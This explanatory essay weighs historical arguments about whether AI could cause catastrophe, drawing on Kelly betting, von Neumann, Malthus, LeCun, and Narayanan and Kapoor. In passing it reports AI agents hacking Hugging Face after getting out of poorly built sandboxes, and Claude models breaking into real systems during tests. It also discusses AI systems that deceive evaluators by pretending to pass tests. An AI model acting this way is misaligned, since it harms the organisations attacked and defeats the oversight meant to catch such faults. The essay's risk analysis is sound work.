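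People with no money at stake discount warnings too. In his review of the book, Scott Alexander suggests that they dismiss a claim as false when it isn't obviously true and would change everything, which would be inconvenient. He admits to treating warnings about falling sperm counts and dying insects in much the same way. This habit failed badly in early 2020, when COVID had not yet spread beyond China and journalists called a pandemic speculative. But it also limited the response to fears of overpopulation, which still led governments to sterilise millions of people by force and could have led to far worse.

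In a Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) responds to the list of ignored risks by citing failed predictions, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Shariatmadari then concedes that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a company's product is dangerous, and that the company would call it safe 99 times in 100 if it were safe and 90 times in 100 if it were dangerous. When the company calls it safe, the 5 percent should fall only to about 4.6 percent. The reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, but discounting it just leaves the estimate near 5 percent. The same discount applies to research that a company pays for, as the makers of leaded petrol did, so a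 lack of published evidence of harm may also mean little. None of this could raise 5 percent to the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express about AI.

Their near-certainty comes from elsewhere in the book. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier traces it to the claims that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it and that humanity will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky denies that the argument needs the quick jump. Either way, a reader could accept everything in the chapter about ignored warnings and still reject the book's main thesis. Ethics Unwrapped comes close to this position, agreeing that psychological pressures are driving AI developers recklessly forward but declining to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

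### Great transitions harmed the people who lived through them

In a 2026 essay, David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, accepts that technology has made life much better in the long run, but argues that the two largest changes in human history made it worse for most of the people they immediately affected.

Farming produced more food and much larger populations, but by Manheim's account it also led to roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Ordinary people suffered from malnutrition and bigger wars, while the richest and most powerful did very well. Industrialisation gave consumers cheaper goods, but it killed factory workers and filled the cities with pollution and disease. Death rates rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children, until better sanitation began to offset the damage. Manheim estimates that this bad period lasted closer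 to a hundred years. The argument is that if AI transforms society on the same scale, it will probably also do harm before it does good.

Manheim grants some clear exceptions. Vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control helped people immediately and went on helping them. Refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles arguably did too, though the harm done by refrigerator coolants makes that example questionable. Manheim suggests an explanation: technologies that help people directly usually keep doing so, while those that change how people produce things or organise themselves mostly benefit those who already have power, often at everyone else's expense.

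AI would change both production and organisation, so on this view its benefits so far are weak evidence about the next stage. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, but the worst problems of both came later.

Manheim ends the essay with a forecast that assumes superintelligence has arrived by 2040 and that transhumanists (people who want technology to take humanity beyond its natural limits) agree the result is at least moderately good. On those assumptions, Manheim gives odds of 2:1, or two chances in three, that people will also widely agree that AI clearly did more harm than good for some period along the way. Because the forecast assumes a good outcome, it doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Manheim finds Yudkowsky's fear of extinction entirely plausible, but the history of farming and industrialisation can't support it, because both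 left humanity far more numerous than before.

Manheim also speculates about how long the bad period might last. If the bad period that followed the start of farming lasted 10,000 years and the one that followed industrialization lasted 100, the same ratio would make the next one last about a year. But any two numbers have a ratio, so this one predicts very little. It also doesn't show how bad that year would be, and a year of nuclear war or engineered plagues would be far worse than a year of unemployment and riots.

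Manheim acknowledges in the essay that the evidence is thin. Farming and industrialisation inspired the thesis, so they can't also test it. To find more cases, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history. It listed agriculture, writing, iron-working, fossil fuels, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. When asked about their near-term effects, it listed only benefits. Manheim then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it first affected, and ChatGPT made that case. Manheim admits that this question was leading. Manheim also concedes that, with so few cases and so many differences between them, people's views about what is different this time could easily outweigh the historical pattern. The right comparison for AI may even be the arrival of a new species, not other technologies.

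Readers of the essay raised some fair objections. Cities had been deadly since Roman times and poor children had always worked, so industrialisation did not create all of the misery. Electricity and the telephone spread with much less suffering. Societies may also have learned from the industrial period. Sewers, factory laws and public health departments did a lot to end its worst harms, and a country that already has such institutions might get through the next transition faster, unless AI moves too quickly for them to keep up.

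The part of the argument that still holds is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI will work out well because technology always has. Past technology may have worked out well for people born later, but that is little comfort to those who will have to live through the change.

### A good bet can still be too large

Alexander (2023), in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, starts from a premise that sceptics would accept, that technology is a great bet. The essay agrees with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to whom it responds, that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s only made the world burn more fossil fuels. A world that had fully embraced nuclear power might have had one or two more Chernobyls, but it would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die from fossil-fuel pollution every year. On this view, leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide were bets that society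 lost and mostly recovered from, and they are no reason to stop betting. But nobody should stake everything on a single bet, however good, and Alexander thinks that building a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

The reasoning comes from a rule for gamblers that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Imagine a gambler who can bet repeatedly at even odds, so that a win pays as much as the stake. The gambler wins with probability *p* and stakes the same fraction *f* of the money in hand each time. Each win multiplies that money by 1 + *f*, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run the share of wins will be close to *p*, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

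growth = *p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20 percent each time. (Alexander's own example has a 75 percent chance, for which the rule gives half.)

Staking more looks attractive because it raises the average result. If the gambler stakes everything on each bet with a 60 percent chance of winning, each bet multiplies the average holding by 1.2, so ten bets multiply it by 1.2^10, or about 6.2. But the gambler keeps any money only by winning all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. About one gambler in 165 ends up with 1,024 times the original sum, and the rest have nothing. The table shows what happens to a starting sum of $1,000.

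| Stake each time | Average after ten bets | Middle result after ten bets | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $1,480 | $1,223 | None |
| 100 percent | $6,192 | $0 | 99.4 percent |

Alexander applies this to two imaginary worlds. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50 percent chance of going badly. A handful of people die in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other, people try ten technologies like AI with the same odds, and humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

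The result in that example depends mostly on the 50 percent figure. If each of the ten technologies had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 90 percent of the time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, humanity would survive 99.999 percent of the time.

Kelly's rule can't settle which of these risks would be acceptable. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula treats losing everything as infinitely bad and forbids staking everything if there is any chance of losing it, no matter how large the prize. Alexander notices this difficulty and grants that even the first vaccination had some minute chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. Taken literally, the rule would have forbidden vaccination, which Alexander obviously doesn't want. There must therefore be some probability of loss below which staking everything is acceptable, and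 showing that AI is above it requires separate evidence about AI.

It is also doubtful that AI is an all-or-nothing bet. Some of Alexander's readers replied that AI research consists of many projects, each a small bet. A gambler who follows Kelly's rule and keeps winning will make larger bets as the winnings grow, and AI's losses so far have been small compared with everything people have. An advocate would answer that the early bets were small only because the systems were too weak to take over. Winning them shows little about a system that could take over, and developers might not notice when the stakes had changed. AI could also go badly without causing extinction. A disaster that killed millions would be terrible, but survivors could rebuild, and Kelly's rule would allow some bets that risked one.

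Other readers pointed out that refusing to build AI is also a gamble, because AI might help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Alexander partly accepts this, and calls it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else in a century or two. But this is a better argument against giving up AI for ever than against waiting. AI could still be built later, and waiting would be the riskier choice only if the chance of a nuclear war in the meantime were quite high.

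The casino comparison also fails because a gambler risks their own money, while an AI company would be risking everyone's lives. A gambler can end the risk by leaving, but if one AI company stopped, another might take the same risk. Kelly's rule is for a single gambler managing their own money, so it doesn't address how to get several companies to hold back at once.

### Growing power makes each mistake larger

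The oldest version of the last argument is by the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped develop both the computer and the hydrogen bomb. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), published in Fortune magazine the year after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, he argued that industrial society had lost its room to expand, a safety factor it had relied on since the eighteenth century.

Von Neumann argued that people used faster transport and communication to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits mostly set the pace. Armies, companies and states came to cover more ground, and while there was ground left to cover, this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By 1955 the largest effects of technology extended over roughly the whole Earth, and there was nowhere left to expand. He therefore believed that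 the crisis came from the power of technology, rather than from accidents, human errors or any particular invention. That power was useful and dangerous at the same time, and the more useful a technique was, the more it could destabilise the world.

The cases in the previous section fit this pattern to some extent. Asbestos mostly harmed people who worked with it or lived near it. CFCs from spray cans in Europe and North America helped open a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But growing power also makes people better able to notice and repair damage, and scientists found the hole using instruments in Antarctica. Von Neumann's argument shows that the largest possible mistake gets larger, but not that large mistakes become more likely.

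Advocates of a treaty to stop superintelligence also have difficulty citing him for support, because he thought banning particular technologies was a false solution. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that even military secrecy works for perhaps five years. A ban would have to be enforced worldwide, and a world with an authority able to do that would already have solved its international problems. He also believed that industrial civilisation would accept such a ban only after the feared disasters had happened. The Montreal Protocol later showed that this was too pessimistic, at least for a product with affordable substitutes and few manufacturers.

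Von Neumann's forecasts were mixed. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, long before most people had heard of the problem. But he also expected that energy might be free within a few decades, and that governments would by then probably be deliberately altering the climate. He predicted that by 1980 the crisis would probably have gone far beyond anything seen before. He also warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. He ended hopefully, writing that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble."

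The physicist Michael Nielsen extends the argument to AI in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He argues that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would obey its owners and too little about how much power it would give to whoever controlled it. A perfectly obedient one could do enormous damage on behalf of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He particularly fears what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks that science will probably discover one eventually and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner. Yet he agrees with von Neumann that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology has created, and he would leave this one to future generations if superintelligence were not on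 the horizon.

Alex Flint (2021), in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, tries to make the case for concern with as few assumptions as possible. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems will have goals of their own, or on how fast they will improve:

1. Every powerful system so far, from the courts to Google's search engine, has needed people as working parts. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that don't.
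2. People steadily improve whatever they can tinker with. They have never been able to tinker with human minds in this way, but they could tinker with every part of an AI system.
3. People will therefore gain power quickly, over years or decades, even if they later lose it to the machines.
4. Quick gains in human power have raised existential risk in the past.
5. By default, then, people should expect AI to raise it too.

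Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world, which would probably end badly for the teenager and for everyone else. It might go well if the power came slowly, as the teenager grew wiser. But companies were rolling out AI as fast as supply and demand allowed, and Flint thought market forces were unlikely to have produced the wisest speed. Flint grants that some quick gains in power have lowered existential risk, and claims only that the risk has risen over the long run.

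A reader objected that the fourth premise, the historical one, makes the argument circular. Before 1945 no technology gave people the means to wipe themselves out. Michael Faraday's work on electricity in the nineteenth century greatly increased human power without bringing humanity close to extinction. His work led, much later, to computers and AI, but to say that it therefore raised existential risk is to assume that AI is dangerous, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

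Flint partly anticipated the charge of circularity and left AI out when describing how risk had grown. The best reply builds on that omission. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases both came from gains in scientific power, and they are dangerous whether or not AI is. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can still agree that human extinction is more likely now than it was in 1900, so the argument need not assume that AI is dangerous.

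But the reply leaves much less history to argue from. Flint describes existential risk as rising with human power for ten thousand years. Without AI, the record consists of thousands of years in which power grew while the risk of self-inflicted extinction stayed close to zero, then a rise in risk since 1945 from a couple of technologies. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so even that rise is a judgement about how bad a nuclear war or a plague could get.

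An advocate could improve the argument by weakening the fourth premise to a claim about catastrophic risk. The advocate could then also cite the industrial wars of the twentieth century, which killed tens of millions of people with weapons that earlier armies did not have. Medicine and modern farming would count against the premise, because they have made catastrophes such as smallpox and famine much rarer. The record would then show that a large gain in power can both create a new kind of danger and remove old ones, but only evidence about AI itself could show which effect will be larger this time.

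## The case that past alarms are a reason for doubt

Sceptics point out that people have often feared humanity's growing technological power for bad reasons. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic in which people believed it would destroy society or the world. He concedes that many technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but argues that panic inflates the concern until nobody can think clearly about it.

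Andreessen dismisses extinction mainly on the grounds that AI is a machine with no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then uses the history of panics to explain why so many people believe otherwise. But that explanation is useful only once somebody has shown that the belief is wrong, and the toaster comparison doesn't show that. AI doesn't have to be alive to do harm that nobody directed. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

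Andreessen also advises readers to discount what AI safety researchers say because they are paid to raise alarms. By the same reasoning, readers should discount his reassurances, because he invests in AI. He seems to stand by the essay, since in January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-released a conversation about it, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for research behind today's AI, makes a similar historical argument. In June 2023 he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing for fear that people would lose their memories, and that the Catholic Church had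 opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of doctrine. When Bengio said that AI was unlike earlier technologies because it could design better versions of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

The Church was right about printing, though, because printed pamphlets helped the Reformation spread and the Church lost control of doctrine in much of Europe. LeCun's reply to Bengio is not much better than the Church example. No computer of the 1970s could design its own successor, so the fact that those computers did no harm is weak evidence about one that can.

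LeCun's argument from engineering is more serious. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (March 2024), he points out that nobody discovered a general principle for making jet engines safe. Engineers refined the design over decades, and the better engines were also the safer ones. He expects AI to develop the same way, with developers correcting faults as they appear. Speaking to The Hub (2023) before the Toronto debate, he compared asking for safe human-level AI now with asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He said that if people can't make it safe, they won't build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets after the 1950s. The car example is awkward for a sceptic because people judged the danger too great before anyone had driven a nuclear car, and advocates want them to do the same with superintelligence.

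By October 2026 LeCun had not changed his mind. He told Forlini he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the Hugging Face incident on the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that were supposed to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable". In 2023, however, he had told The Hub that early systems would be safe to work on partly because developers would keep them in a sandbox. A competent team could probably have built a better sandbox, but preventable harms can still happen, as the deaths in leaded petrol factories did.

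### Forecasts with numbers behind them

LeCun also cites the easily mocked fear that jazz or comic books would ruin the young. Sceptics can make a stronger case from forecasts that learned people supported with calculations and still got badly wrong.

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while food production could grow by at most a fixed amount in the same period. By his arithmetic, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but only ten times as much food. He concluded that hunger and other miseries would always hold the population down. This was roughly true of earlier centuries. But since 1798 the world population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion, and most people eat better than their ancestors did. Farmers raised their yields much faster than Malthus thought possible, and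 richer families chose to have fewer children.

Paul Ehrlich had the same fear and predicted when it would come true. *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968, began by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests in Asia when the book came out. The danger was not imaginary, since plant breeders had worked on those varieties partly because they feared hunger too, but Ehrlich was wrong to announce that the effort had already failed.

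In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, writing about nanotechnology, imagined a microscopic machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings, or ten hours, there would be about 68 billion of them. In less than two days, if they did not run out of material, they would outweigh the Earth. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity by default. He proposed building a superintelligence first. Nobody has built a machine like the one Drexler imagined, and Drexler later argued that useful nanotechnology would not need one. The episode is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it gives little reason to distrust other advocates, such as Bengio.

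Malthus and Ehrlich each projected population growth while assuming that people would do little in response. Population did grow very quickly, but farmers, plant breeders and parents all changed what they did. Sceptics can reasonably suspect the same mistake in arguments that project the growth of AI's abilities but leave out the people who would notice the danger and react.

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium gives a better account of the history than Andreessen's. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, whereas Andreessen thinks panic greets every important technology. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. The popular fear began only after the First World War. Landau-Taylor also thinks older religious movements are an imperfect match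 for this fear because they expected a divine utopia, while Andreessen calls concern about AI a cult in that tradition. If Landau-Taylor is right, sceptics can count only about a century of comparable predictions, and far fewer of them than Andreessen's "every new technology" would suggest.

Some of those predictions are hard to score. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly from the air. The Second World War did include the bombing of cities, and Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. European civilisation survived, but tens of millions of people died, so Baldwin's warning was correct if catastrophe means millions of deaths. Landau-Taylor's list is therefore much better evidence against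 predictions of extinction or total collapse than against predictions of catastrophe.

Nuclear winter is a doubtful entry for another reason. It was predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as the models had predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than expected. These are fair criticisms of the models, but the prediction itself remains untested. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a conditional prediction, about what will happen if anyone builds a superintelligence, so uneventful years before then can't refute it.

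Andreessen asks what would falsify the prediction of an AI catastrophe, and the software expert Daniel Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, calls it vague and unfalsifiable. They are right to ask people who warn of catastrophe for claims that could be checked before one happens, but a prediction may be true even if nobody can test it safely.

There is also some evidence that people overrate unfamiliar dangers. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. Both lay groups thought X-rays much less risky than the experts did, perhaps because everybody was used to them. With AI, however, experts also disagree with one another. Forlini notes that of the three researchers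 who shared the 2018 Turing Award, only LeCun is not deeply worried.

### What caution costs

Sceptics also argue that most technologies have done far more good than harm. Andreessen claims that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, but nobody could measure that. Child mortality is better evidence. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. This record doesn't make any particular danger less likely, but it does mean that a society that blocks a new technology will usually be giving up something good.

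As an example, LeCun said in Toronto that the Ottoman Empire had banned the printing press and that some historians thought the ban hastened its decline. The effect of such a ban on an empire that lasted six centuries is impossible to measure. Economists have measured the harm done by caution in a more recent case.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines Japan after the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Nuclear power had supplied nearly a third of the country's electricity. Within fourteen months every reactor had stopped, and power companies were burning more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

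Some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts. Neidell and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of prices from other changes that affected the whole country after the disaster. They found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that in 21 large cities, higher prices were associated with more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less.

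They estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the effect were the same everywhere. An earlier estimate put deaths from the evacuation around the plant at 1,232, many of them frail, elderly people. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. The economists conclude that the decision to stop nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

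That comparison needs some care because nearly all the deaths on the accident's side came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. The figure of 1,280 is an estimate with a margin of error, so its small excess over 1,232 means little unless the rest of the country is included. The government also urged people to save electricity, and if people responded more strongly in the regions that had lost the most nuclear power, the study would wrongly attribute some of the deaths to prices. On the other hand, the study leaves out any deaths from the extra air pollution. The journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), drops the comparison with the accident from its abstract but keeps it in the text.

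A bigger difficulty is that Japan shut its other reactors after the accident, so the shutdown could only prevent future ones. Suppose that running those reactors for the four years would have created a 10 percent chance of another accident as deadly as the first. Closing them would then have saved about 120 lives on average, many fewer than the number of people who died because of the shutdown. To justify the shutdown by the lives it saved, one would have to believe that a much deadlier accident was fairly likely.

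Even with these limits, the study supports the sceptics' important point that excessive caution can cause harms that go unnoticed. No death certificate would have listed the price of electricity as the cause, and the people who died in the cold did not look like victims of a safety policy.

The comparison with AI is looser because Japan gave up a technology it already had, while slowing AI would mostly postpone benefits nobody has seen yet. Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and calls developing it a moral obligation. A sceptic who demands testable evidence that AI is dangerous should also demand testable evidence that it will deliver these cures.

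Advocates' well-known reply is that people can make up for a delay but not for an extinction. If AI can cure cancer, it will still be able to in ten years. Sceptics answer that this doesn't help anyone who dies of cancer in the meantime. Delays can also last much longer than anyone planned. For example, most of the reactors Japan had before the Fukushima accident have never restarted.

Two people could agree about the value of a life and the permanence of death and still disagree about delaying advanced AI, because they disagree about the probability of extinction. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than were lost to it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion,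 or about 1 in 1,300. An advocate of delay who thinks an extra year of safety research would cut the chance from 10 percent to 9 percent would expect the delay to save 80 million lives. A sceptic who puts the whole risk at 1 in 100,000 would expect it to save at most 80,000. Counting people who are not yet born would heavily favour the advocate.

### How much doubt is justified

The failed predictions justify a low starting probability for any new alarm. Someone who knows only that a few learned people are predicting the end of civilisation should assume they are probably wrong. But it is a mistake to rely on that starting probability alone, because it doesn't reflect anything people have learned about AI.

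Even a sceptic who starts by putting the danger at 1 in 1,000 would have to raise that to about 9 percent after seeing evidence that is a hundred times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The sceptic might examine the evidence, find it weak and reasonably stay close to 1 in 1,000, but the stories of Malthus and Ehrlich can't replace that examination.

Landau-Taylor objects to leaps from the possible to the imminent, and wants an argument with no steps missing before believing a prediction of doom. In April 2026, Landau-Taylor thought that technology did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation.

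For AI, at least part of that gap has been closing quickly. In 2023 LeCun bet that language models like those behind ChatGPT would disappear within five years, because he thought they were too hard to control and lacked components essential for human-level intelligence. More than three years later they still dominate the field and can do far more than they could then. The bet runs until 2028, but a record of failed predictions should also include sceptics' forecasts that turn out wrong.

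Fast progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive soon, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. The Hugging Face incident is more relevant to that question, but careless engineering could produce such incidents whether or not superintelligence would be deadly. The incident should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk of extinction only slightly. It should do more to lower a sceptic's confidence in the companies building AI, and LeCun's comparison with turbojets depends on those companies being good at engineering.

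## The view that AI's harms will be ordinary ones

Some people accept that technologies have done serious harm but see no reason to expect AI to wipe out humanity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, and think institutions can mostly handle its harms as they have handled others. Other critics focus more on the companies selling AI than on the technology, and look to the history of tobacco for clues about how those companies will behave.

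Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to keep improving and to transform the economy over several decades, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. In a later guide for their newsletter of the same name, they object to being called sceptics, though they argue that the case for expecting an AI takeover is badly supported. The guide restates their central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. If so, there are many chances to change course between an advance in the laboratory and its effects on society.

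### Lessons from electricity, factories and cars

Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity took about forty years to make American factories much more productive. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people.

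Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to go through similar stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster invention speeds up only the first stage.

Safety concerns slow the later stages further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they took more than two decades because developers could not let unsafe cars learn by crashing on public roads. Hospitals also have reason to be careful. A tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an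 infection.

Competition can push companies to cut corners on safety, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists industries where it did: American steamboats and mines in the nineteenth century, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. Customers could not easily judge the safety of a product, nor workers the safety of a factory, so careless companies saved money while other people suffered the harm. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same thing happening with self-driving cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road, and General Motors later closed the business. Waymo, which had been more cautious, took the lead.

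This history is less comforting because many people died before effective regulation arrived. Exploding boilers killed more than 2,000 people on American steamboats before Congress passed an effective inspection law in 1852. The United States had no federal safety standards for cars until 1966, and by then road accidents had killed more than a million Americans. Deaths per mile have since fallen by more than three quarters, so regulation helped. But if catastrophe means millions of deaths, a normal technology can cause one, as long as it does so slowly. The cases support the narrower claim that such technologies leave society intact and able to correct its mistakes.

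Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a counterexample. When a car crashes, investigators can usually find out why, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so companies have had little reason to change and regulators have been slow. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media. Leaded petrol was closer to social media, because nobody could trace a particular child's difficulties to one company's fuel.

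### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on the companies that build and use AI to prevent accidents, with regulators filling the gaps. One precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this approach could fail if a single company became so large that its mistake hurt nearly everyone, and they see this risk as a reason to prevent such concentration. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because Castle Bravo was a military accident and armed forces often work under looser safety rules than civilian companies.

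On misuse, they argue that developers can't build an AI that only does good. If a criminal asks for a persuasive email to an office worker, the AI can't tell whether it is writing an advertisement or a phishing message, because the harm depends on what the criminal does with the email. They would therefore rely mainly on email filters, safer web browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they favour restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for them. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix software faults before attackers find them.

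Defences outside the AI work well against attacks that are individually small. An email filter can miss one message in a hundred and still be very useful, but a defence against engineered plagues has to stop every one. Safeguards inside the AI may still be useful. Amodei writes that Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, in a reply to critics that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such safeguards can hinder casual offenders.

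Narayanan and Kapoor use "misalignment" to mean that an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user although nobody wanted it to do harm. The standard thought experiment is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world to get the materials. They respond with the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI that took orders so literally would fail many small tests of this kind before anyone trusted it with something important.

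Advocates worry more about an AI that passes the small tests because it is pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine an AI's internal workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. The main dispute is over whether detection would keep up. Examples from ordinary engineering can't settle it, because bridges and boilers behave the same whether or not they are being inspected.

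In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected their uncertainty about its path, and further measurements soon ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor think research may likewise show that the true risk of a paperclip-style disaster is zero. But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and astronomers took the 2 percent seriously enough to point their best telescopes at the asteroid. They could also study it from a safe distance, whereas some of the most informative observations of a very powerful AI may be possible only after someone has built it.

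Evidence from 2026 fits parts of their account. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected to the real internet. This is the sort of ordinary failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and stricter limits on what the models could reach would have prevented the break-ins.

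The incidents pose two other problems for them. The incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so some of AI's risks arise before deployment. One took place in January 2026 but Anthropic found it only in August, and an owner has to notice that a robot is misbehaving before switching it off and redesigning it.

Slow adoption is also a better argument about benefits than about harm, because the barriers that delay AI's useful effects may do little to delay some of the dangerous ones. A new medicine has to go through trials and a new factory needs permits, even if a very capable AI designed them. Criminals don't wait for approval, and the models that broke into those systems acted without it.

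Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. They thought researchers were nowhere close to it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to the commentator Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That isn't recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation would gradually take over more of AI development. But their claim that researchers are nowhere close to recursive self-improvement is much harder to defend than it was in 2025.

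### Resilience instead of prevention

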